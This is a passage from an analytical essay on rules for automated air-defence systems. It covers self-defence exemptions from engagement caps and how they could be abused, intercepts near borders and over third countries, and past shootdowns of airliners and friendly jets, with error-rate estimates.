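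In Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*, a former drafter of such letters found no Iranian attack that could justify the war and no proof that one was imminent. Omani mediators had expected talks to continue the following week. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* adds that President Trump had announced the "Official END" of the 2025 war, and that the statement identified no Iranian attack on either country after it. Iran's 2024 attacks on Israel had followed Israeli attacks on Iranian officials and Iran's allies.

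The critics' main legal point is that the existence of an armed conflict determines which rules govern the fighting, not whether either side had a right to start or resume it. They give the example of Russia, which was already in a conflict with Ukraine when it invaded in 2022. They are also right that the speech the department quoted doesn't fully support its position. In the quoted passage, a former legal adviser said that a state need not reassess *imminence* before every action in a continuing conflict. The department extended this to necessity and proportionality, which the passage doesn't mention.

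Khachatryan accepts that Iran's first strikes on Israeli and U.S. military targets began as lawful self-defence, but rejects that justification for its attacks on a gas complex in Abu Dhabi and a hotel in Dubai, because the United Arab Emirates had not attacked Iran. The tanker attacks of July 2026 broke a truce, but Khachatryan regards the U.S. strikes made in response as a reprisal, meaning force used to punish a past wrong rather than to stop an attack. Khachatryan says the same of Iran's strikes in response to Israeli operations in Lebanon. The law prohibits armed reprisals, but a machine programmed to return fire could carry them out routinely.

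If a cap had exempted self-defence, both governments could have declared nearly all of their strikes exempt. Under the theory of a continuing conflict, the exemption would also have stayed open between rounds of fighting, for months or years. A court might eventually reject such claims, but the Oil Platforms judgment came sixteen years after the first U.S. attack.

### How the exemption's holder could abuse it

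Troops have already used self-defence to get around limits on attack. When U.S. Marines entered Fallujah in 2004, their orders restricted them to self-defence. According to Corn, the same orders said that anyone openly carrying a weapon was showing hostile intent unless there was evidence to the contrary, so the Marines could attack a class of people on sight. Corn accepts that the purpose was to spare civilians, and that most attacks of this kind in Iraq and Afghanistan would have been lawful under the ordinary law of war. In Afghanistan, NATO had separate rules for attacking people who showed hostile intent but posed no immediate threat. A military lawyer told Corn that units often cited self-defence instead of asking higher headquarters for authority under those rules. This is one anonymous account, but a defensive exemption from a cap would give commanders the same incentive to avoid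 asking for authority.

One way to abuse the exemption is to place a system where somebody will attack it. Corn reports that some units drew insurgents out so that they could fire on them in self-defence, a practice known as "baited self-defense". Uncrewed systems make good bait because losing one kills none of the owner's personnel. A government could send an armed drone boat along a disputed coast, wait for a patrol craft to shoot at it, and let the drone boat sink the patrol craft under the exemption.

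A rule could deny the exemption to systems sent into contested areas. Planners would have to mark these areas on a map beforehand, since each side may regard the same water as its own. The rule would leave troops and convoys there less protected, though they may need fast air defence more than anyone. To reduce this risk, it could exempt systems protecting people in those areas when they intercept weapons in flight, and count all other uses towards the limit. Commanders could still use soldiers as bait, though few would do so as readily as they would use unmanned systems. Human supervision is also weakest in these areas because the enemy can jam the communications link. Breaking Defense reports that under the 2023 U.S. directive, the supervisor can be somewhere else and the weapon may still fire if the network fails.

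Commanders could stretch the interception clause by drawing a large defended zone. A circle with a radius of 5 kilometres covers about 79 square kilometres, and one with a radius of 50 kilometres covers a hundred times as much. If the airfield at its centre is 20 kilometres from a border, the larger circle reaches 30 kilometres into the neighbouring country, and the system could shoot down every uncrewed aircraft in that area without any of them counting towards the cap. If the zone moves with a drone, the exemption can apply almost anywhere the owner sends it.

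The safeguard is to list fixed protected assets and tie the radius of the zone around each one to the time the defence needs. A battery that needs 100 seconds would get a radius of 5 kilometres against a drone flying at 50 metres a second and 25 kilometres against a cruise missile flying at 250. Ships and convoys aren't fixed assets, so crewed vessels would need a small zone that moves with them. Governments will also be reluctant to publish a list of what they most want to protect, and outsiders can't check a secret one. The rule also wouldn't stop a state from building an outpost beside a border and then adding it to the list.

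Software that infers intent from weak signs is least trustworthy before a war, when a mistaken shot could start one. Commercial UAV News' *The Rising Threat Landscape* notes that a small military drone in busy airspace often can't be told apart from a commercial or hobby drone. Suppose software watches 1,000 aircraft approach a border in a tense but peaceful year, and two are attacking. If it recognises both and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, it produces about ten false alarms, so about five out of six of its targets are harmless. In a raid where 900 of the 1,000 are attacking, the same error rate produces one false alarm.

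A drafter can require an observed act, such as a weapon in flight on course for the zone, and leave judgements of intent to people. But the other side may then get the first shot. In 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. The U.S. Navy then received more permissive rules, and the following year the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacker and killed 290 people. Gaston (2017) quotes a British soldier's warning that a very narrow right of self-defence means "a much higher risk of guys going home in bodybags". The risk is smaller for a ship that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, as the interception clause allows, than for a foot patrol, which cannot stop bullets.

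An army can call a strike on a launcher "force protection" and record it as exempt. To catch this, the system should log what it fired at, the target's track, where its fire landed, which asset it was protecting and who drew the zone. Reviewers could then apply the burden of proof from *Oil Platforms* and count every engagement against the limit unless the log shows an incoming weapon. If a battery reports 40 interceptions in a day and the review finds that six were strikes on launchers, those six would come off the next day's allowance for outward fire. They should not reduce the battery's freedom to intercept, because gaps in the radar data could make reviewers count real interceptions against the limit, which could then leave a city undefended.

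One reviewer would need ten hours to check those 40 engagements at fifteen minutes each, so after a large raid reviewers would have to check only a sample. A government that reviews its own forces can also alter the logs or keep them secret, and a review cannot undo a strike that has already started a war. Such a log would not reveal baiting, because it would show a real missile coming in. To detect baiting, the reviewers would also need the order that sent the system there.

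## Setting conditions for intercepts near borders and over third countries

A battery that fires only at real incoming missiles and logs every shot accurately can still kill people in a neighbouring country. The interception clause proposed earlier specifies what a system may shoot at without using up its cap, but not where the interceptor and the wreckage may land or whose airspace they may cross.

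### How defensive fire crosses a border

An interceptor that misses may keep flying. On 15 November 2022, during a Russian missile barrage against Ukraine, a missile hit a grain facility at Przewodów, a Polish village six kilometres from the border, and killed two workers. Ten months later, Polish prosecutors concluded that the missile was Ukrainian, according to The Moscow Times (2023). The Kyiv Independent (2023) reported that investigators believed Ukraine had launched two S-300s, Soviet-made air-defence missiles with a range of 75 to 90 kilometres. A safety mechanism should have destroyed them at a certain height, but it failed for unknown reasons, according to an earlier report in The Kyiv Independent (2023).

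Interceptors can also hit the people they are protecting. *Russia Launches Drone and Disinformation Attack on Poland* (Bryjka and Wójtowicz, 2025) counts 21 Russian drones that entered Poland on the night of 9–10 September 2025. Polish and allied jets shot down three or four. That night, the roof of a house in the village of Wyryki-Wola was torn open, and the owner blamed a drone. A week later, Meduza (2025) relayed a Polish newspaper's account that an AIM-120 missile from a Polish F-16 had hit the house without exploding. In September 2026, prosecutors concluded instead that an F-35 had fired an AIM-9X Sidewinder, whose warhead exploded on the house and damaged neighbouring buildings and two cars (Hromadske, *Poland closes probe into F-35 missile that hit house*, 2026). Nobody was hurt. Dutch F-35s were flying that night alongside Polish F-16s, so an ally's pilot probably fired the missile.

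Debris from a successful intercept can still kill or injure people on the ground. On 17 March 2026, debris from a ballistic missile that Emirati defences had intercepted killed Ismail Salim Khan, a 47-year-old Pakistani labourer who was running for a shelter in Abu Dhabi. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian harm, lists both the Iranian and the Emirati armed forces as "suspected belligerents" in his death. Debris from another intercept injured four people in Riyadh the next day. By 26 March the UAE had lost eight civilians in the war, but published totals do not separate deaths caused by debris from those caused by direct hits.

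Khan died in the country that fired the interceptor, but near a border the wreckage may land on the other side. Wreckage from an object flying level at height *h* takes about √(2*h*/*g*) seconds to fall and keeps moving forward. A drone hit at 2 kilometres while flying at 42 metres a second lands about 840 metres further on. A ballistic missile hit at 20 kilometres while moving horizontally at 1,000 metres a second could scatter pieces up to 63 kilometres ahead. Air resistance or a steep dive would shorten both distances. Drone wreckage usually falls close to the point of interception, but missile wreckage can reach another country.

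A defence can also divert a weapon without destroying it. A Russian drone hit an apartment building in Galați, Romania, on 29 May 2026 and injured two people. Romania's president said that Ukrainian air defences had probably hit it and changed its course, according to Just Security's *Drones Over Europe*. Jamming can also divert drones. Three weeks earlier, three Ukrainian drones had crossed from Russia into Latvia, and one exploded at an oil storage site 40 kilometres from the border. According to Just Security's *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States, Russian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures*, most accounts blame Russian electronic warfare, though it is unclear whether Russia meant to send the drones there.

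### Intercepts over a third country or by an ally

Jordan lies between Iran and Israel. On the night of 13–14 April 2024, its air force shot down dozens of Iranian drones in Jordanian airspace, according to FDD's *Sidestepping Tensions With Israel, Jordan Helps Repel Iran With U.S.-Led Coalition* (2024). The cabinet said the falling shrapnel caused no injuries or significant damage, and it justified the intercepts as self-defence, saying the objects endangered Jordanians. DW quotes a student in Amman who rejected her country's involvement in the war. Comments from Tehran then appeared to threaten Jordan, and Amman summoned the Iranian ambassador, according to RNA News' *Amman and allies insist Jordanian actions were self-defence*. Marwan Muasher, a former foreign minister, told the Atlantic Council that the intercepts were meant to "prevent an escalation", since a full war between Iran and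 Israel would probably harm Jordan.

Turkey relied on its allies on 4 March 2026, when NATO defences in the eastern Mediterranean destroyed an Iranian ballistic missile that had flown over Iraq and Syria towards Turkey. Debris from the interceptor fell in Hatay province and hurt nobody, according to *Turkey says NATO defences destroyed incoming Iran missile* (Gumrukcu, 2026). Turkey's foreign minister, Hakan Fidan, protested to his Iranian counterpart by telephone. Senior Turkish officials did not mention Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which provides for consultations when a member feels threatened.

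Rudaw's *NATO intercepts fourth Iranian 'ballistic' missile in Turkish airspace* (2026) lists three more intercepts that month. Turkey warned Iran after one over Gaziantep on 9 March. It asked its allies for more Patriot batteries after another near Adana on 13 March, reportedly of a missile heading for Incirlik airbase. The last came on 30 March. *Turkey says NATO defences downed fourth inbound Iranian missile* (Toksabay and Gumrukcu, 2026) reports that Iran denied authorising the first three launches and proposed a joint investigation. Fidan replied that Turkish radar had traced the missiles to launch sites in Iran. Both statements could be true if someone launched the missiles without authority.

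### Consent, airspace and neutrality

Every state has exclusive sovereignty over the airspace above its territory, so a foreign force normally needs the state's consent to intercept something there and must keep to the terms of that consent. Just Security's *Legally Available Options in Response to Russia’s Penetrations of NATO Airspace* (2025) gives the example of a state that permits force only against drones entering sensitive areas. An ally that shot down a drone elsewhere in the country would violate the sovereignty of the state it was helping. To hit the missile of 4 March while it was still over Syria, NATO would have needed Syria's consent or an argument from self-defence.

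A state has more freedom to destroy a drone over its own territory than to fire on a crewed aircraft. A drone has no right to life, so the state may treat shooting it down as law enforcement. Most experts think a state may fire on a crewed jet only if the conditions for self-defence are met. The European Policy Centre's *Shooting Down an Enemy Aircraft is Far from Simple Under International Law* makes a similar distinction between the drones over Poland, which might have been armed, and the Russian fighters that entered Estonian airspace later that month. An exemption limited to uncrewed targets therefore also has a firmer legal basis at a border than one that covers crewed aircraft.

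Neutral states must use the means at their disposal to stop either side's military aircraft from crossing their airspace, and may shoot them down if they refuse to leave. This duty arguably gave Jordan a reason other than helping Israel to intercept Iranian drones, though it would also apply to Israeli aircraft on their way to Iran.

An ally that shoots down weapons outside its own airspace usually relies on collective self-defence, which requires a request from the state under attack. The Lieber Institute's *Dilemmas of Defense* (2025) examines the American intercepts of Iranian weapons bound for Israel in 2024. It concludes that if Israel was the victim of an armed attack, the United States appears to have met the tests of necessity and proportionality, since it only stopped projectiles and took no further action against Iran. It also concludes that direct military intervention ends a state's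 neutrality, even when the intervention is lawful.

The law on accidents is less settled. A state violates its neighbour's sovereignty when its jamming pushes a drone across the border, even by accident. Both Just Security articles on these incidents lean towards the view that a prohibited use of force requires some intent, but suggest that ignoring a foreseeable risk may be enough. They leave open whether this could apply to Ukraine when it fires air-defence missiles close to another state's border. An army that programs a battery to fire towards a neighbour, knowing how often its missiles fail to self-destruct, would find it hard to argue that the result was unforeseeable.

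### Shooting down drones over Ukraine

ABC News' *Poland urges NATO to destroy Russian missiles, drones before they land* (2026) reports that Poland wants its allies to find ways to stop Russian missiles and drones before they land in Europe. One option that governments and commentators have debated during the war is for NATO states to shoot drones down while they are still over Ukraine.

Intercepting drones over Ukraine would give defenders more time and keep the wreckage outside NATO territory, although it could fall where Ukrainians live. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour takes 40 minutes to cover the last 100 kilometres to the border, long enough for a person to identify it and choose where to hit it. Ukraine could consent to the intercepts and ask for help. Völkerrechtsblog argues that NATO and EU members have had legal grounds for collective action since 2022, and that the drones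 over Poland only made it more urgent. The American intercepts of 2024 are a partial precedent, because U.S. forces stopped weapons outside Israeli airspace without attacking Iran.

The argument against NATO intercepts over Ukraine is that NATO would be joining the war. Russia says it would treat any aircraft in Ukrainian airspace as a legitimate target. Mykhailo Soldatenko, speaking to Lawfare, suggested that Russia might be using incursions to show it is serious and to warn NATO states to look after their own airspace first. If allied jets flew over Ukraine, Russia might shoot one down and kill the pilot. Using ground batteries in Poland or uncrewed interceptors would avoid the risk to pilots, but NATO would still lose its neutrality.

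The scale of the commitment also depends on which drones NATO shoots at. Most drones over western Ukraine are presumably aimed at Ukrainian targets, and one that is 100 kilometres from Poland can still change course. NATO would lose much of the extra time if it waited until a drone was clearly heading for its territory, but shooting at every drone within reach would mean taking part in Ukraine's air defence every night. Governments may have good reasons to do that, but a defensive exemption shouldn't leave the decision to an air-defence system.

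Shooting down drones over one's own territory has been less risky so far. Romania's parliament authorised this in 2025, but the armed forces did not use the authority until July 2026, when F-16 pilots shot down three drones in three days. *NATO member Romania shoots down stray drones from Ukraine war* (McGrath and Ghirda, 2026) reports that Romania first established that the drones were Russian, then summoned the ambassador and expelled a diplomat. The incursions continued, and *NATO firmly condemns Russia for violating Romanian, Polish airspace* (Dumitrescu, 2026) reports that NATO ambassadors met on 12 August to discuss new violations of Polish and Romanian airspace.

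### Why these incidents did not escalate further

After the explosion at Przewodów, the Polish president could at first say only that the missile was Russian-made and that nobody knew who had launched it. Russia and Ukraine both used S-300s, so software that inferred the attacker from the type of missile could easily have blamed Russia. According to Babel, CNN reported that Ukraine had told the United States and its allies that it tried to intercept a Russian missile near the site. The day after the explosion, NATO's secretary general said that Ukraine was not at fault and held Russia responsible because its attacks had made the defence necessary. The allies had a provisional answer within a day and could wait ten months for the prosecutors' conclusion without acting on a guess.

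Denials also made it easier for governments to avoid escalating. Turkey could treat the launches as something other than the start of a war without believing Iran's denial that it had authorised them. Russia denied sending drones into Poland deliberately. Polish prosecutors later traced them to mobile launchers in Russia and occupied Ukraine but could not establish who had ordered the flights, and they closed the case in October 2026, according to PCh24.pl's *Zeszłoroczny atak dronów niewyjaśniony. Prokuratura umorzyła śledztwo* (2026). But denials can also make matters worse. Bryjka and Wójtowicz found that Russian channels were already blaming Ukraine while the drones were still in the air. A government that believed those channels, or a machine that relied on them, would have responded against the wrong country.

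Private contact helped governments that were already inclined to restraint. Fidan telephoned Tehran on the day of the first intercept. Even Belarus, Russia's ally, claimed to have exchanged information with Poland and Lithuania during the September incursion, according to the Arms Control Association's *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland*. The Associated Press's *NATO jet shoots down what's believed to be a Ukrainian drone* (2026) reports that Ukraine apologised after a NATO jet shot down a stray Ukrainian drone over Estonia in May 2026, while Russia threatened to retaliate if Ukraine launched drones from the Baltic states.

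Simpler explanations for the restraint are that the damage was small and that Russia and Iran may not have wanted a war with NATO. A handful of incidents can't show which factor mattered most, or whether restraint would have held if an interceptor had killed fifty people. But the telephone calls, statements and investigations took hours, days or months. In the invented duel between armies A and B, the two systems fired back at each other six times in two minutes, before any minister could have made a call. So these cases support quick interception only where retaliation stays slow.

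### What each condition costs in warning time

Governments can agree in advance who may fire over whose territory, at what, and under whose command. On 19 May 2026, Romanian F-16s based in Lithuania shot down a drone over Estonia under the direction of a Latvian control centre. The drone entered Estonian airspace at about noon and fell at 12:14, after the pilots identified it by sight and fired one missile, according to the Estonian Defence Forces' *Romanian fighter jet downed a UAV in Estonian airspace* (2026). The four countries could hardly have negotiated such an arrangement in 14 minutes, though they may have had more warning than that. Estonia says the jets were already on a training flight, but Romania's defence ministry says they took off after an alert at about 11:03, according to Marica's *Romanian F-16 shoots down drone in Estonia during NATO air policing mission*.

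A no-fire sector blocks the directions in which a stray interceptor could reach a neighbour. If a battery stands *d* kilometres from a straight border and its missiles can fly *R* kilometres, the blocked directions extend arccos(*d*/*R*) on each side of the shortest line to the border. For missiles with a range of 90 kilometres and a battery 60 kilometres from the border, the sector extends 48 degrees on each side, or about a quarter of the compass in total. At 30 kilometres from the border, it extends 71 degrees on each side.

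Suppose this battery can hit targets up to 40 kilometres away, and a cruise missile flies straight over it towards the border at 250 metres a second. A no-fire sector would cut the time the battery has to hit the missile from 320 seconds to 160, because it would have to stop firing when the missile passed overhead. A sector like this might have saved the two workers killed at Przewodów, but Ukrainians in the path of the Russian missile might have died instead. Guns and small interceptor drones that cannot reach the border could still be used in the blocked directions.

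Requiring a person to approve intercepts near a border is easy for one slow drone but difficult for a salvo. Approval also doesn't protect against a faulty missile. Poland's operational commander had directly ordered the shot that caused damage at Wyryki-Wola. Prosecutors called the damage an "unavoidable collateral consequence", and it may remain secret whether a person or the equipment failed, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Rakieta w Wyrykach, Dlaczego śledztwo zostało utajnione?* (2026). A person can, however, judge whether a drone is dangerous enough to justify firing over a village or towards a neighbouring country.

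The table compares these costs for a single target. It assumes that the battery detects the drone and the cruise missile 40 kilometres away, and that two minutes remain for the ballistic missile.

| Condition | Drone, 16 minutes of warning | Cruise missile, 160 seconds | Ballistic missile, 120 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent agreed in advance | None | None | None |
| Consent by a five-minute call during the raid | About a third | More than all of it | More than all of it |
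| No-fire sector towards the border | No warning lost, but no shots after the drone passes overhead | The same | Possibly the only shot |
| Approval in 15 seconds | Under 2% | 9% | 13% |
| Sending up a jet to identify the target, 14 minutes | Nearly all of it | Not possible | Not possible |
| Notification after firing | None | None | None |

These figures suggest different treatment for slow and fast weapons. A border clause could read:

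> An interception needs no separate approval if all wreckage, and the interceptor if it misses, are predicted to land where the government has consented to defensive fire. A person must approve any other interception, unless the target is a ballistic missile on course for a listed asset.

The exception is the hardest part to justify because it lets a defender protect its own city by putting a neighbour's villagers at risk, without anyone weighing the two at the time. Without the exception, a salvo could kill many people while an officer worked through the approvals. The two governments should agree on the exception beforehand, and the neighbour may reasonably ask for something in return, such as warning sirens linked to the battery's radar or compensation for damage. If they cannot agree, the defender could move its long-range batteries further from the border, though it would lose some coverage.

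The system should automatically notify the neighbouring government when an interceptor fails or heads for the border. A stray missile travelling at 1,000 metres a second covers 60 kilometres in a minute, so the message may come too late for people to take shelter, but the government would receive it before having to explain an explosion. The message should give the time, the type of interceptor and the predicted landing area. It should not assign blame, since the official account of Wyryki-Wola took a year to settle. It should also leave out the battery's position, which an enemy could use. If the two governments don't trust each other enough for a direct link, a third country could relay the message.

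## Protecting civilian and friendly aircraft

The interception clause exempts fire at missiles and uncrewed aircraft, so it protects an airliner only if the defenders recognize it as one. In at least three cases since 1988, crews on high alert have fired on airliners they had failed to recognize, killing 504 people in total. The evidence on these cases is uneven, since the U.S. military investigated its own ship in 1988, Canada's investigators lacked full access to the evidence in the Iranian case of 2020, and much of the detail about the Russian case of 2024 comes from a leaked statement.

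### Three airliners

On 3 July 1988 the U.S. cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force also used. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the captain had less than five minutes to decide how to respond. A crew member queried the aircraft's transponder, the device that answers radar with an identifying code, and received a military code that Iranian F-14 fighters used. The airliner was not sending that code. The ship's query equipment did not follow moving targets automatically and was probably still receiving replies from around the airfield, so the code may have come from another aircraft.

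One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else questioned the F-14 label. The aircraft did not answer the ship's radio warnings. In the last half-minute a crew member reported that it was descending, but later analysis of the ship's data did not support this. The captain gave the order to fire, so automatic firing was not the cause. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewing the investigation, wrote that the Aegis sensors had collected accurate data and that nobody had advertised the system as able to identify aircraft types. He was the country's most senior officer judging his own forces, and he was generous in concluding that the captain had "no other prudent or responsible course".

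Neither side had closed the airspace. The United States had warned that aircraft in the Gulf could be at risk if they did not identify themselves, but few airlines changed their routes. The chairman put most of the blame on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight, although he thought the pilots probably hadn't known about it.

Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 left Tehran on 8 January 2020, about four hours after Iran had fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that U.S. forces used. Iran expected a counterattack and had moved air-defence units close to the airport. One of them, a Tor-M1 short-range missile vehicle, shot down the airliner and killed all 176 people aboard. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) gives the sequence, mostly from Iran's own reports:

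- At 06:12 the airliner takes off with civil and military clearance.
- At 06:13:56 the operator detects it and classifies it as a threat, probably a cruise missile.
- At 06:14:19, by Iran's account, the operator tries to report the target to a coordination centre, but the message does not arrive.
- At 06:14:39 the operator fires, 43 seconds after detection.
- At 06:15:09 the operator fires again.

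The unit's direction system was probably 105 degrees out of alignment, which made an aircraft climbing from the southeast appear to come from the southwest, the direction of Iraq. The operator had standing orders not to fire without authorisation. Janes (2020) reports that the centre he couldn't reach had cleared the same flight for take-off four minutes earlier.

Iran's military had rated the risk of mistaking a departing airliner for an enemy as "low". It kept Tehran's airspace open, sent airlines no warning and relied on military clearance of each take-off. It rated the risk higher near the Iraqi border, where controllers emptied four air routes from about 05:15. The U.S. aviation authority had barred American airlines from Iranian airspace at 03:40, but Ukraine was not on its distribution list. Canada's investigators concluded that senior Iranian officials had put defence ahead of civilian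 safety. Canada was not neutral, since it had lost 55 citizens and was seeking reparations, but that conclusion fits the decisions Iran itself described.

On 25 December 2024 Russian missiles exploded near Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243 as it tried to land at Grozny during a Ukrainian drone attack. The damaged aircraft reached Kazakhstan and crashed near Aktau, killing 38 of the 67 people aboard, according to FLYING's *Russia Admits to Azerbaijan Flight Shootdown* (2025). The best account of the firing is a leaked statement by Captain Dmitry Paladichuk, who commanded the vehicle that launched the missiles. The Insider's *Russian officer's report on December passenger plane strike published by Azerbaijani media* judges it most likely authentic and cites a recorded call in which he confirmed writing it.

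Paladichuk wrote that his crew detected a target at 08:11 and reported it to a command post, which ordered him by telephone to destroy it. Fog hid the target from the vehicle's cameras, and his only working link to the command post was a mobile phone with an unstable signal. The first missile was launched at 08:13:33. The system reported a miss 14 seconds later, and one second after that he ordered another shot. The target was flying at 118 metres a second, or about 425 kilometres an hour. The Insider treats its speed and height as signs of a crewed aircraft, but it mistakes the distance in Paladichuk's statement, eight kilometres, for the height, which was at most 1,300 metres. A jet-powered drone or a cruise missile could also have flown at that speed and height, but the target was moving nearly three times as fast as a typical Ukrainian drone, which was a good reason to ask what else it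 might be.

The official accounts are hard to reconcile with Paladichuk's, in which two people chose to fire. President Putin blamed a "technical malfunction" in October 2025. In April 2026 Russia and Azerbaijan issued a joint statement attributing the crash to the unintended activation of an air-defence system, according to The Insider's *Moscow and Baku announce resolution of conflict over AZAL airliner shot down*. Paladichuk had an obvious interest in showing that he had followed orders, but his detailed timings deserve more weight than the official accounts, because the joint statement was part of a diplomatic settlement and Russia had closed its criminal case without holding anyone responsible.

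Paladichuk does not explain why airliners were still approaching Grozny more than two hours after his unit received orders to go to readiness level 1. Kazakhstan, which leads the crash investigation, had confirmed by December 2025 that weapon fragments damaged the aircraft. AZERTAC's *Joint opinion of experts of Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan, Russia, and ICAO* (2025) says the final report should analyse the cause in more detail.

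### Friendly aircraft

Military aircraft should be easier to recognise, since many carry encrypted transponders and the defenders often share a command with the pilots. Yet during the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radars, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The system reported the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. That battery was in automatic mode, and it fired after an officer ordered the crew to make the launchers ready.

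On the night of 21–22 December 2024, during a drone and missile attack by Yemen's Houthi forces, the U.S. cruiser Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. It destroyed one, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed the other. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The ship's friend-or-foe equipment had failed repeatedly, and the watch crew did not know it wasn't working. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the crew also believed all friendly aircraft had landed. After the first report of the mistake, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. Navy investigators called the decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent", a much harsher judgement than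 the captain of the Vincennes received.

The loss of three U.S. F-15Es over Kuwait on 2 March 2026 is harder to explain. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) says that Kuwaiti air defences shot them down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew survived. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* relays reports that a single Kuwaiti fighter launched three missiles. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) says that video points to shots at visual range. A former F/A-18 pilot told the outlet that one launch might be an accident but three could not be. Iranian pilots later claimed that their low-level raid had caused the confusion, but Binnie notes that nobody has corroborated even the report of a single Kuwaiti fighter.

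If that report is right, a pilot close enough to see the jets still misidentified them three times. Visual identification had also failed in 1994, when two U.S. F-15 pilots misidentified two U.S. Army helicopters over Iraq and shot them down, killing 26 people. On 4 December 2026, a U.S. F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to a preliminary finding quoted by Slayton (2026) in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*.

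### Whether human approval prevents these mistakes

A person appears to have chosen to fire in every case above except the F/A-18 of 2003, unless the official account of Grozny is correct, so human approval does not guarantee the safety of civilian and friendly aircraft. But a list of shootdowns leaves out every airliner that an officer recognised in time, and it doesn't show how often people and machines each decided to fire. If people approved 95 of every 100 engagements, and machines decided the other five but made twice as many mistakes per engagement, people would still account for about nine in ten of the mistakes.

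The Tehran case is the strongest evidence for requiring approval, because the operator fired without it and the centre that should have given it knew about the flight. A launcher that stayed locked until the centre replied would probably have saved everyone aboard, but it would have been useless against a real cruise missile while the link was down. Iranian officials suggested that an overloaded network might have caused the link failure, and Canada's investigators found this consistent with their own assessment. A saturation attack could easily overload a network too.

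At Grozny, by Paladichuk's account, the operator's commander asked for an order and got one. Paladichuk mentions no check against a list of flights, and the command post may have known little beyond the figures it received by telephone. On the Vincennes, the computers had accurate altitude data, but a person reported something else. The chairman suggested showing on the main display whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, which might have helped the captain more than a second officer's approval.

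Approval helps most when the approver has information the weapon's crew lacks, such as a list of departures or a picture from civil radar. An officer looking at the same faulty screen adds little except delay. A cap that brings in another person only after ten engagements would have prevented none of these losses, since no unit fired at more than three aircraft.

The second missile at Grozny also matters for how a cap counts engagements. If a rule treats shoot-look-shoot as one engagement, a crew can fire again without reconsidering what the target is. It is unclear whether withholding the second shot would have saved anyone. Putin said that both missiles exploded within metres of the aircraft. Iran International's *Ukrainian Flight Shot Down As Misidentified Target, Iran Final Report Claims* says that Iran's final report on the Tehran case concluded that the second missile probably had no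 effect. Still, identifying the target again before the second shot takes only a few seconds, and there may be people aboard.

### How small errors add up

An error rate that sounds negligible can still produce several disasters over a long war. The following figures are purely illustrative. Suppose that a defence tracks 200 civilian aircraft during each of 200 raids, and that each track carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a wrongful engagement:

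200 × 200 × 1/10,000 = 4

The defence should expect four shootdowns over the whole war. The chance of at least one is about 98 percent, even though the chance in any single raid is only 2 percent. Reducing the chance of any shootdown during the war to 5 percent would require an error rate of about 1 in 780,000. Even the original rate of 1 in 10,000 would be hard to establish in a test. A tester would need about 30,000 civilian tracks without a mistake to be 95 percent confident that the rate was no higher than that.

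The assumption of 200 tracks per raid fits a busy region better than a single airport at night. Tehran's main airport had handled 30 flights on 8 January, 21 arrivals and nine departures, before Flight 752 took off. With 30 tracks per raid, the expected number of shootdowns over 200 raids falls to 0.6, which is still more than a government would accept if it knew the figure beforehand.

The calculation spreads the risk evenly, but real mistakes are likely to cluster. A misaligned radar gives the wrong direction for every aircraft it tracks, and a failed transponder receiver affects every friendly jet. The same four shootdowns would result if 198 raids carried no risk and a fault in the other two raised it to 1 in 100 per track. A low average rate in tests would then be little reassurance. A more useful safeguard would be for the system to check its own alignment and receivers continually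 and stop firing automatically when a check fails.

### Closing the airspace

Closing the airspace reduces the number of civilian aircraft at risk, whatever the error rate. If it removed 95 percent of the tracks in the example, the expected number of shootdowns would fall from 4 to 0.2. It also relies less than any other safeguard on the judgement of a crew under attack. Ukraine closed its airspace to civil flights when Russia invaded in February 2022.

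Closing airspace is a heavy burden for a country that faces raids every night but wants to keep its airports working. A government planning an attack may also fear that an early closure would warn the enemy. That fear would have excused Iran only until it launched its missiles, four hours before Flight 752 took off.

Aircraft already flying need time to land or leave. An airliner 200 kilometres inside the closed area, flying at 250 metres a second, needs more than 13 minutes to get out. Controllers can easily clear the airspace before a drone raid that takes hours to arrive. They cannot clear it before a ballistic missile arrives, though a properly working radar is least likely to confuse that weapon with an airliner. A rule should therefore treat the airspace as closed only when controllers have accounted for every aircraft in it. A published notice is not enough. Iran's notice for the four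 border routes appeared at 10:23, about five hours after controllers had begun emptying them.

Closing airspace does little for friendly military aircraft, which have to keep flying. The Gettysburg's crew mistakenly believed that they had all landed. As a simple check against this mistake, the carrier could send every ship a running count of aircraft launched and recovered, and no ship would fire automatically while the numbers differ.

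### Transponders and corridors

A transponder check is better at identifying friendly aircraft than hostile ones. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an article on a personal website, says that before each missile launch, Gettysburg's system automatically sends an encrypted challenge that only friendly units can answer, and that a valid answer blocks the shot. A missing answer is much weaker evidence that the target is hostile, because its transponder or the ship's own receiver may have failed.

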